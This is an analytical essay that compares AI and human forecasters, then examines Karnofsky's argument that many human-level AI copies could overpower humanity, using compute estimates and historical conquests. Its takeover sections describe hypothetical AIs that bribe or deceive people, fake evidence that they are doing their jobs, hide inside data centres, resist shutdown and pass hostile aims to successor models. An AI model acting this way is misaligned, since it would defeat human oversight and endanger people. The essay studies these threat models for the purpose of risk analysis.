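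The contest uses two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are about how a series of published figures, such as a share price, will change. Market questions come from forecasting websites and are often about one-off events. AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above their median forecast on market questions. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each and combines the forecasts of several models.

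"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because it means only that luck could plausibly explain the gap. Luck could easily explain the gap in Cassi's overall result (p = 0.41). The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, about 0.15, are also too high to establish a difference, but they give more reason to suspect one.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems in July 2026 were answering different questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of each set of questions but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. This is the main objection in *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. In 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams and make revisions as news arrives, and earlier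 randomised trials found that teams do better than individuals.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. It applies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because they mentioned teams. Good Judgment also complains that some market questions are hardly geopolitical. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

Another worry is that AI systems may copy market prices. In an earlier round, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had an almost perfect correlation (0.994) with the prediction-market prices it had seen. A system that repeats the market price will score well, because the price already combines the judgement of many people. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecasting American interest-rate decisions relied heavily on market prices and did about as well as the market. Superforecasters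 had beaten the market on such decisions, for instance by keeping their forecast at 100 per cent before the cut of September 2025.

Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will probably beat the human score by luck eventually. At that time, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters were almost 50 per cent more accurate than the nearest AI on market questions, but that lead had gone by July. Luck and copying might explain part of this rapid change, but AI almost certainly improved as well.

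### New questions for both sides

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. Its professional forecasters work as a team of ten, and the AI entrants, which Metaculus calls bots, cannot see the team's forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question.

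On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability they gave to what actually happened, divided by the probability the professionals gave it. The last column of this table converts each result into a probability, for a case in which the professionals gave the true outcome a 50 per cent chance:

| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' probability when professionals say 50% |
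|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times out of ten.

But the contest was too small to rule out a real difference. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points, so either team could truly be ahead by about that much. Metaculus would need nearly 600 times as many questions to show that a lead as small as 0.26 points was real.

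Individual people still did well. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below the professionals, much worse than the ten best bots alone. Extra forecasters improve a team's forecast only if they are reasonably good and make different mistakes.

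The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament open to both people and AI. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and an AI came third (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer tournament, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people. He now works with Preseen, the company whose AI came third in the spring, and he warns that these tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

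Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than a team of trained people at geopolitical forecasting, and no contest so far shows that it has. They expected AI to stay roughly level with people because they think people are near the limit of what anyone can predict. But AI matching people does not establish that people are near that limit.

### A ceiling or a crossing point?

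If people are already near the limit, AI would improve until it matched them, then stop. If the limit is far above human performance, AI would match people and keep improving. The scores would look the same in both cases at the moment of parity. The last two Metaculus contests can't show which case is true, because the change between them could easily have been due to luck.

Scott Alexander's essay *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. It responds to Daniel Reeves, who thinks forecasting may be close to its limit. Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent for American football and 6 per cent for films' box-office takings. Such small gains from so much human effort may mean that there was little room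 left to improve.

Alexander answers that sports leagues deliberately keep matches unpredictable. Salary caps, for example, stop rich teams from buying all the best players. World affairs have no such rules. On Metaculus, the professionals' Brier scores are 0.13 better than guessing 50 per cent every time, about three times the markets' improvement in the sports study. Sport is therefore a poor guide to the limit on forecasting accuracy in geopolitics. That limit also varies by question. It is low where the outcome depends on chaos, as with the weather on a distant date, and much higher where the answer depends on facts that someone could find out.

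Alexander then makes rough guesses about the size of the remaining gap, based on past advances such as the improvement of chess programs since they first beat the world champion. If a market dominated by very good forecasters gave an event a 50 per cent chance and the event happened, his guesses imply that the best possible AI would have given it between 54 and 62 per cent on average. He admits that the calculation is crude, and chess may be a misleading comparison because a program can practise by playing itself millions of times.

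Even the top of that range is far from perfect foresight, but it could still be very valuable to a trader or a general who makes thousands of decisions.

De Neufville has a more practical reason to expect further progress. AI forecasters still make mistakes that look easy to fix, such as failing to read some web pages. He thinks their main advantage is speed and capacity, since an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Most human forecasters never have time to read this kind of evidence, so some of the error they regard as irreducible may be reducible.

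Better contests could help show whether AI forecasting has reached a ceiling or is still improving. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline. Good Judgment wants a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions. If successive AI models became much better at other work while their forecasting scores stayed level with those of human teams, a ceiling would be the natural explanation. A growing lead over those teams would rule out a ceiling at the human level.

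At the true limit, no extra information or correction can improve a forecast. Researchers need not wait years to test whether people or AI have reached it. They could give the same AI ten times as long to research each question and see whether its accuracy improves. They could also average the human and AI forecasts. If the average reliably beats both the people and the AI, neither had reached the limit.

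Even if the ceiling is real, an AI that only matched professional forecasters in accuracy would still have an advantage over them. A team of professionals takes days over a question, so an organisation can consult it on only a few important decisions. The AI could provide a forecast for every decision the organisation makes.

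## Could AI no smarter than people outmatch humanity by numbers?

An AI no better than a skilled professional could still do the work of millions of professionals at once. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky supposed that AI could do anything a person can do from a computer at home, but no more. He argued that if such systems worked together against humanity, they could kill, enslave or imprison everyone, because they would soon rival people in numbers and resources.

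He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. They could be dangerous even without bodies on Earth. He grants premise 3, that AI differs from people only in speed and number, but disputes premise 4, that humans will keep control of fast and large things as they have before.

### One training run's worth of workers

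Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies:

copies for one year = operations used in training ÷ operations one copy uses in a year.

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations a year, and 10³⁰ operations could run about 320 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Because the copies can run around the clock, they would work as many hours in a year as 1.4 billion people with full-time jobs.

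Karnofsky expects the number of AI copies to keep growing. They could earn money to rent more chips, and could also find ways to run more copies on each chip, so their population might soon reach billions.

His inputs come from *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 forecast in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. His footnotes show that he assumes each copy needs a tenth of the computation to run that her central estimate gives, and that his training budget is ten times what she expected to be available in 2036. Each change multiplies the number of copies by ten. Without them he would get 3.2 million copies, although by Cotra's estimates such a small training budget would probably not produce human-level AI.

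Karnofsky says that Cotra's central assumptions would give an even larger AI population than his. This holds if training uses as much computation as she thought human-level AI would need. Her median estimate was about 10³⁵ operations, as quoted in *Counting AGIs* (2024), a survey of such estimates. Combined with her estimate of the computation needed to run each copy, that gives more than three trillion copies. The same formula can therefore give an AI population anywhere from the size of a large company's workforce to hundreds of times the world's population.

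### The sum in 2026

Cotra's forecast has proved too slow. She expected effective computing power for training to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Most of the error came from algorithms, which made each operation about three times as useful every year, when she had expected a gain of 30 per cent. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model moved its central date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's newer growth figures, his version gives 2030.

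If faster progress in algorithms means that human-level AI takes a smaller training run, the developer will have fewer chips to run it on, so Karnofsky's starting population will be smaller.

AI companies rarely publish the figures needed to repeat the calculation, so outsiders estimate them from chips and electricity. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) estimates that a leading model of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train and has 1.3 trillion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word). At two operations per active parameter, each token takes 2.6 × 10¹² operations. *Counting AGIs* reports that Davidson treats ten tokens a second as a human pace of work. At that pace, one copy uses 2.6 × 10¹³ operations a second.

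| Assumptions | Operations to train | Operations per second per copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| Computing Cotra expected in 2036, with her running cost | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |
| Cotra's estimates of what human-level AI needs | 10³⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 trillion |
| A leading model of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 million |

The 2026 figure is 200 times smaller than Karnofsky's, and it is uncertain. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* derives the same training estimate by assuming that a company ran 300 megawatts' worth of chips for three months at 40 per cent of their full speed. But the largest training run that Epoch AI has identified, for the model Grok 4, used only about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

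Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, and running it takes two for each token it produces. The compute used for training can therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the model learned from, whatever the model's size. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay noticed a rougher version of this rule and concluded that the population would stop growing once developers ran out of text. The 2026 model would have learned from roughly 170 trillion tokens. A developer would need about 200 times as much text to reach 320 million copies, and Nesov expects text to run short from 2027. Companies could still increase the population by buying more chips than training requires.

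### Counting the chips instead

A company owns or rents much more computing power than it uses for any one training run. In 2024, final training runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing, according to Epoch AI. Counting from the chips that run models for customers is therefore more direct.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's chips produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would match the thinking of 80 million people. But AI often uses more words than a person for the same job. On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what took a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's output would match the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two methods and estimated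 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

These workers could do only the tasks that AI could already handle, so they were not equivalent to 7 million human employees. Dividing the same computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses gives 100,000 workers.

The blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* objects that calculations like Karnofsky's ignore memory. A model must sit in a chip's fast memory to run at a useful speed. The chips that trained GPT-3 had enough computing power to run about 125,000 copies at once, but enough memory for only about 90. However, one stored copy can serve many users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that a rack of 72 recent chips can hold a trillion-parameter model and, if each request includes 8,000 tokens of background material, answer about 870 people at once before it runs short of computing power. With 25,000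 tokens per request, the number falls to 130. Memory is thus a smaller obstacle than the essay suggests, but it matters most for long, complicated jobs, which would presumably include defeating humanity.

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, could have produced at the end of 2025 by running Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. Its estimate is 20 billion tokens a second for short requests and 500 million for very long ones. At ten tokens a second per worker, that equals 50 million to 2 billion workers. The world's hardware could therefore already support Karnofsky's number, but Kimi K2.6 cannot do everything a person can do at a computer, and no single company controls all those chips.

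Epoch expects the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a population of 1.6 million AIs would pass 320 million in a little over four years.

### What copying adds to headcount

Even if each copy were no cleverer than an American, a single workforce of 320 million copies of one AI model would be very different from the United States, whose roughly 340 million people disagree about many things.

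Copies of an AI don't need to be raised or educated, so a company with spare chips can start another thousand AI engineers almost immediately. A country that wants more engineers has to wait about twenty years for children to grow up and finish their studies. The difference is one of scale, since people also multiply and train their successors, but much more slowly.

AI models can share skills in a way that people can't. When an experienced surgeon retires, most of the skill is lost, because surgeons can't put everything they have learned into words. Copying a model's parameters transfers everything it has learned, including what no one could explain. Epoch AI suggests that millions of digital workers could build up knowledge much faster than people if they learned on the job and pooled the results. For now, most models stop changing when their training ends, so their copies have to pass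 on new lessons in writing, as people do.

Copies of one model also start with the same aims, which no human army or company has ever done. This is also a difference in kind, but it does not guarantee cooperation. Two people who both want to be king are enemies because they share that aim. Copies would cooperate fully if they all wanted the same state of the world, but they might compete if each wanted to keep itself running. They also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

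Copies of an AI can coordinate faster than people because they can exchange messages faster than people can read them. They may also have a different kind of advantage, because a copy may be able to predict what another will do by working out what it would do itself, and no two people are alike enough to rely on this.

A population of AIs with only human-level abilities could therefore still differ in kind from humanity. Karnofsky's argument depends more on these differences than on the exact number of AIs, because small, well-organised forces have sometimes defeated far larger populations.

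### When more agents help

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The solution shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds, and a computer has checked the proof. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent roughly 100 years without stopping, or one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year.

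The agents probably did not work 10,000 times as fast as one agent would have. Many may have followed dead ends or repeated one another's work, and it is unclear how long 100 agents would have needed. The origin of the idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents laboured in a direction that people had given them.

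Numbers are especially useful in this kind of search, because only one agent has to succeed and a computer can reject all the wrong answers. If each of n agents independently has a chance p of finding the proof, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each agent independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, at least one of 100 agents will succeed about 10 per cent of the time, and at least one of 10,000 will succeed more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Real copies of an AI may do better than this because they can build on one another's partial results, or worse because they tend to make the same mistakes.

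Other jobs gain much less from extra agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 set-ups, each with the same token budget. On financial analysis, where agents could study different parts of a question separately, a team with one agent in charge did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Agents in the teams used much of their budget talking to each other.

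These teams were tiny compared with OpenAI's 10,000 agents, but the work of communicating grows quickly with team size. If every member has to keep in touch with every other, a team of n has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty agents make 190 pairs, and 10,000 make about 50 million.

Cursor, which makes coding tools, ran into similar trouble when it had many agents write one program. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes how the company gave the agents equal status and let each one lock the files it was changing. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because most were waiting for a lock. Without a leader, they also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor got better results by having some agents plan the work and others carry it out, much as a human company does.

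Being identical can make matters worse. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a chip. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) reports that the team did well when it had hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each copy could pick a different one. Then the copies tried to compile Linux, a single enormous program. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files, chosen at random, with an existing compiler, so that each copy ran into different bugs.

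Working in teams also uses up computing power that Karnofsky's calculation converts into workers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) found that a lead model with several helpers did 90 per cent better than a single model on the company's own research test, but such a team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Tunguz, an investor relaying OpenAI's figures on his blog, reported that a 40-fold rise in spending on computing bought only three times as many hours of work. More than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed human help.

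The 2022 essay *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* argues more broadly that nobody knows how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrive within a year, and that many industries would have little for them to do. Turning an invention into a product takes prototypes, trials, official approval and sales, all of which involve the physical world or other people. This is a good objection to the claim that the copies would quickly earn a fortune, and it agrees with the arithmetic of bottlenecks. It is weaker evidence that they would be harmless, because breaking into computers and deceiving people require few prototypes.

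The essay concedes that Karnofsky's conclusion does not depend on such large numbers. *Set Sail For Fail?* goes further and argues that one system would be enough if it combined human-level intelligence with greater speed, better memory and better planning. That may be true, but Karnofsky does not assume that AI can plan better than any human could.

### Would the copies act together?

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and he leaves why they might to other essays. A commenter replies that companies will mostly run AI for their own purposes and use other AI systems to supervise it, so a worldwide revolt of AI workers is unlikely. Karnofsky answers that this assumes reliable methods for controlling AI, which nobody has shown to exist.

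The commenter's second point is harder to answer: AIs with different owners must find a way to trust each other before they can conspire, and most methods of building that trust would also help people watch them. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. The commenter asks what would stop a human from pretending to be an AI and asking about the plan.

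This objection is strong for models from different companies, which have no obvious reason to share an aim or trust each other's messages. It is weaker for copies of one model, because a flaw in training would give them all the same unwanted aim. Karnofsky writes that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. Counting only the AIs that would act together would be more accurate, and for now those are probably copies of a single model or of a few closely related models.

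Large numbers help when only one copy has to succeed, as in the search for a proof, but they also make a conspiracy harder to keep secret, and a single leak may ruin it. Suppose that each of 1.6 million copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away. The probability that at least one does so is about 80 per cent. Karnofsky would reply that a single leak may not matter. He expects scattered incidents in which AI systems steal or lie, and doubts that the world would stop using AI because of them. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which most people behave until they see a real chance of winning and then join in quickly. Copies might not need to discuss a plan in advance if each could recognise the same opportunity.

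### Could people switch the machines off?

AI systems run on hardware, and people can cut the power to it. Karnofsky admits that this would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he expects a large population of them to get around it. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting servers for them. They might also take over a company's own servers and fake evidence that they were still doing their jobs. Either would give them what he calls a headquarters, where they could make money, design weapons and recruit more allies until attacking them became too dangerous.

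He suggests that a huge population could fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground. The electricity this would take makes it doubtful with present chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and were equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips. Epoch's earlier estimate of 7 million digital workers assumed 480,000 H100s, so a million workers would draw roughly 75 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 American homes use. A building that housed them would be hard to hide because it would need a large grid connection and a lot of cooling.

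AIs could avoid this problem by hiding inside an existing data centre, because its owner expects it to use a lot of power. The fake evidence is therefore the more serious part of Karnofsky's reply, and the off switch works only if the people in charge of it can tell what their machines are doing. More efficient chips and models would also make a separate headquarters easier to hide.

Another commenter on the essay points out that AIs would gain nothing by defeating humanity if the power stations then failed. They would first need robots that could run mines, factories and power plants, and people would see those robots being built. Someone replied that the AIs would need much less than a whole economy, since they could use existing chips and scrap for decades. Both may be right, but somebody or something would still have to keep the electricity on during those decades. Until robots are numerous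 and capable enough, hostile AIs would have to keep many people alive and working. That would give those people some power over the AIs, but it would not stop the AIs from ruling through threats.

### Would rival AIs hold one another back?

If many companies and governments have powerful AI, perhaps none of their systems can defeat everyone else. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable answer to many stories about new weapons, but says it does not help if the AIs all have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate. His reply assumes the AIs would cooperate, which the objection denies. If they would not, their rivalry could protect people.

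At present, no developer's models could easily outnumber all other developers' models combined. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 28 per cent of the computing power used by the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. The five probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. So even if OpenAI had used all its computing power to run copies of a single model, those copies would have had at most about a seventh of the world's total.

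A commenter on Karnofsky's essay adds that a hostile AI could not safely wait, because people would keep building new AIs that might defeat it. It would have to seize the world's powerful computers early, which would be a very obvious warning. The argument works only if the newer systems don't share the first one's aims. Developers often use one model to help train the next, so a hostile model might try to pass its aims on instead of fighting its successor.

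Competition between countries could also make a takeover easier. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* describes a race between the United States and China for human-level AI, with each afraid that the other will get it first. Both would have reason to build protected sites with their own power supply, staffed by isolated people who put national interests first. Such a site would also suit a hostile AI very well as a headquarters. Each government would hesitate to switch off its best system on suspicion alone, since its rival might not do the same.

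Running only a few human-level systems does not remove the danger either. If most of the world's chips were left to other uses, a system that escaped could rent them and multiply with little competition. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, compares this situation to dry tinder everywhere, waiting for a spark. Rival AIs already using the chips would make such growth harder, but they would protect people only if people reliably controlled at least some of them.

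## What do earlier shifts in dominance suggest?

Machines have never overpowered humanity, so both sides of the debate look to earlier shifts in dominance. Humans gained control of the other apes, a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, and farmers took over most of the land foragers had lived on. The two sides disagree about why the winners won, and therefore about whether AI could win the same way.

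### Better brains or shared knowledge?

Chimpanzees survive only where people leave them enough forest. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are substantially smarter. The essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* sets out this explanation and then questions it. If better individual brains gave people their power over chimpanzees, a machine with a better brain could gain similar power over people.

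Joseph Henrich, who teaches human evolutionary biology at Harvard, attributes human dominance mostly to culture. People copy skills from one another, and improvements build up over generations until everyone relies on techniques that nobody could have invented alone. He calls a population that shares ideas this way a collective brain, and thinks it works better when it is larger and its members are more closely connected.

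Some of Henrich's evidence comes from lost explorers. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, that stranded Europeans starved where foragers had lived for thousands of years, because they lacked the local knowledge that human brains depend on. Camels that escaped from one expedition in Australia did better because they can smell water a mile away.

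People can use such knowledge without understanding why it works. Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains cyanide, and South Americans developed a long series of steps to remove it. When the plant reached Africa without those instructions, people prepared it badly and slowly poisoned themselves.

Henrich also points out that Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who spread across Eurasia about 70,000 years ago and replaced them. DNA evidence suggests that Neanderthals lived in very small groups and that the newcomers had a larger population. But brain size is a crude measure of ability, and Henrich admits that nobody knows what gave the newcomers their advantage.

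### Groups that lost skills

If people depend on a collective brain, a group that becomes small and isolated should lose skills even if its members are as clever as before. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians' entire toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared soon afterwards.

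Henrich explains the loss with a model in which N learners all copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than their teacher by a typical amount α, but results vary by an amount β, so a lucky few do better. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

β(0.577 + ln N) − α.

Skill declines when this is negative. The group needs about 83 learners to keep the skill if α is five times β, and about 1,670 if α is eight times β, as it might be for a harder skill. A shrinking population would therefore lose its hardest skills first.

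Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the history. In small societies, children mostly learn from their parents rather than from the best practitioner, and if everyone does this, the effect of population size disappears. Tasmanians are known to have given up only one artefact, bone points, which were easy to make. They went on making harder things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. Of eight studies that compared population size with other possible causes of complex technology, six found no effect of population.

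An experiment with paper planes supports the same conclusion. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, designs improved over successive rounds when each participant could learn from one earlier plane-maker, but not when they could learn from two or four. The extra designs may have been too much to remember.

A case from Greenland gives better evidence that isolated groups can lose valuable skills. The Inughuit of the far north-west had little or no contact with outsiders from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018) recount in *Introducing the North Water* that the Inughuit had no bows, fishing spears or kayaks by the time Europeans met them. An American explorer counted only 140 people in the region in the 1850s. About 16 migrants from Baffin Island joined them, in the early 1860s according to *Living in an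 oasis*, and taught them to make and use all three. One of the migrants described this to an ethnographer in 1903. The migrants also adopted the Inughuit sledge because it was better than their own.

This testimony makes the loss hard to doubt, but it does not show what caused it. A colder climate with less open water might have made kayaks less useful, but it would not explain why people stopped using bows in a country full of reindeer. Henrich's general point, that even clever people need knowledge they did not discover themselves, is therefore much safer than his formula for how population size affects that knowledge.

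### What the two views imply for AI

If individual brains explain human dominance, the main danger is a single system that reaches what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. A laboratory could in principle create such a system with one new design, and its rivals might have no time to respond.

If culture explains human dominance, a machine would need knowledge as well as intelligence to be more dangerous than a lost explorer. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they start with much of the culture that took people thousands of generations to build. Patel suggests that AI could then add to that culture faster than people can, because copies can pool what they learn. Henrich finds the idea interesting but worries that near-identical AIs would lack the copying errors and chance meetings that led to many human inventions.

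In his model, perfect copying sets both α and β to zero, so the population neither loses nor learns anything. A company could avoid this by keeping an exact copy of its best system and varying the others. Even then, with α at zero and β fixed, raising the population from 1,000 to a million would not quite double the improvement in each generation. The length of a generation would matter far more, since an AI developer can make a new version in months.

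The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) draws a more reassuring conclusion from the cultural account. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, he argues, much as Deutsch does, that the step from chimpanzees to people can happen only once. In his view, that step was gaining symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next. An AI could refine physics, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some. He therefore thinks a sudden takeover by one system is unlikely.

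Vinding adds that human ability covers a wide range. On the Elo scale, which predicts the results of chess games, a beginner is rated about 300, the best human rating is 2,882 and a perfect player might be rated about 3,600. The gap from beginner to champion is more than three times the gap from champion to perfect player. But on these figures, the champion would score only about 1.5 per cent of the points against the perfect player, so the width of the human range does not help even the best human against an opponent about 700 points stronger.

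A newcomer can also displace an established group with a smaller advantage than humans have over apes. When the ancestors of today's Inuit spread east across the Arctic from Alaska, they met the Dorset people, who had language and technology too. The Inuit brought dog sledges, large boats and bows, none of which the Dorset had. Henrich says that the Inuit exterminated the Dorset, while Hastrup and colleagues say only that the Dorset seem to have disappeared around 1300. Either way, better tools and customs were probably enough for the Inuit to replace them, without any difference in brains.

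### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The best-known version of this argument comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the development of AI. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he describes three conquests of the early sixteenth century:

| Commander | Starting force | Opponent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521, two years after landing |
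| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers | The larger Inca empire | Captured the emperor soon after arriving in 1532; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | Wealthy states around the Indian Ocean | Held many of the main trading ports by 1513 |

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined, because a conqueror can start small and recruit. Cortés allied himself with peoples who resented Aztec rule, and each success brought him more allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors.

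The invaders' weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo suspects that the rest of the invaders' advantage came from experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans. Both emperors let the Spaniards come close and became their hostages.

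The conquerors also succeeded despite knowing little about the lands they invaded and being divided among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's side later fought a civil war.

The main objection concerns disease. Smallpox and other infections from Europe killed a huge share of the American population. A society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, so a small army could defeat what remained. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Mexico only with the force sent to arrest Cortés, and that it then killed his allies as well as his enemies. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. These replies are good for Mexico and the Indian Ocean but weaker for Peru, where an epidemic and a civil war had already struck the Incas when Pizarro arrived.

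A different difficulty is that the native peoples were never one side, as a reader of the talk points out, citing Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Many were enemies of each other and sought outside help against the strongest local power. About 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native, so one could equally call the fall of the Aztecs a revolt in which foreigners ended up in power. Some of these allies did fairly well, such as the Tlaxcalans, who kept a favoured status under Spain.

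This changes how the precedent applies to AI but does not make it much less worrying. An AI would not need to fight humanity as a whole if human factions wanted its help against each other. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers are in charge. The most likely early warning would then be a government or company that had won with an AI's help and could no longer risk giving it up.

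AI's position also differs from that of the conquistadors. People have lived with AI systems for years and have written a great deal about how an AI might deceive them, so they should be harder to surprise than the Inca emperor was. But an AI has read much of what people have written about themselves, whereas Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed.

None of these victories came from faster or better brains, and the invaders began with far smaller numbers. They show that a takeover may require fewer AI workers than Karnofsky's hundreds of millions, if a small group can attract allies.

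### Farmers, factories and the debate of 2008

Farming and industry spread without one group conquering the rest, and Hanson expects AI to spread the same way. He argued about this with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson begins with the growth of the whole economy. In essays from the same year, he divided human history into eras of roughly steady growth, each much faster than the one before. For the foraging era he used the growth of population:

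| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 280-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | 60-fold |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | Three weeks to three months | 60- to 280-fold |

The last row is based on only two earlier jumps, and the figures for foragers are rough guesses. But if that row is right, the economy could grow a millionfold in five years or less.

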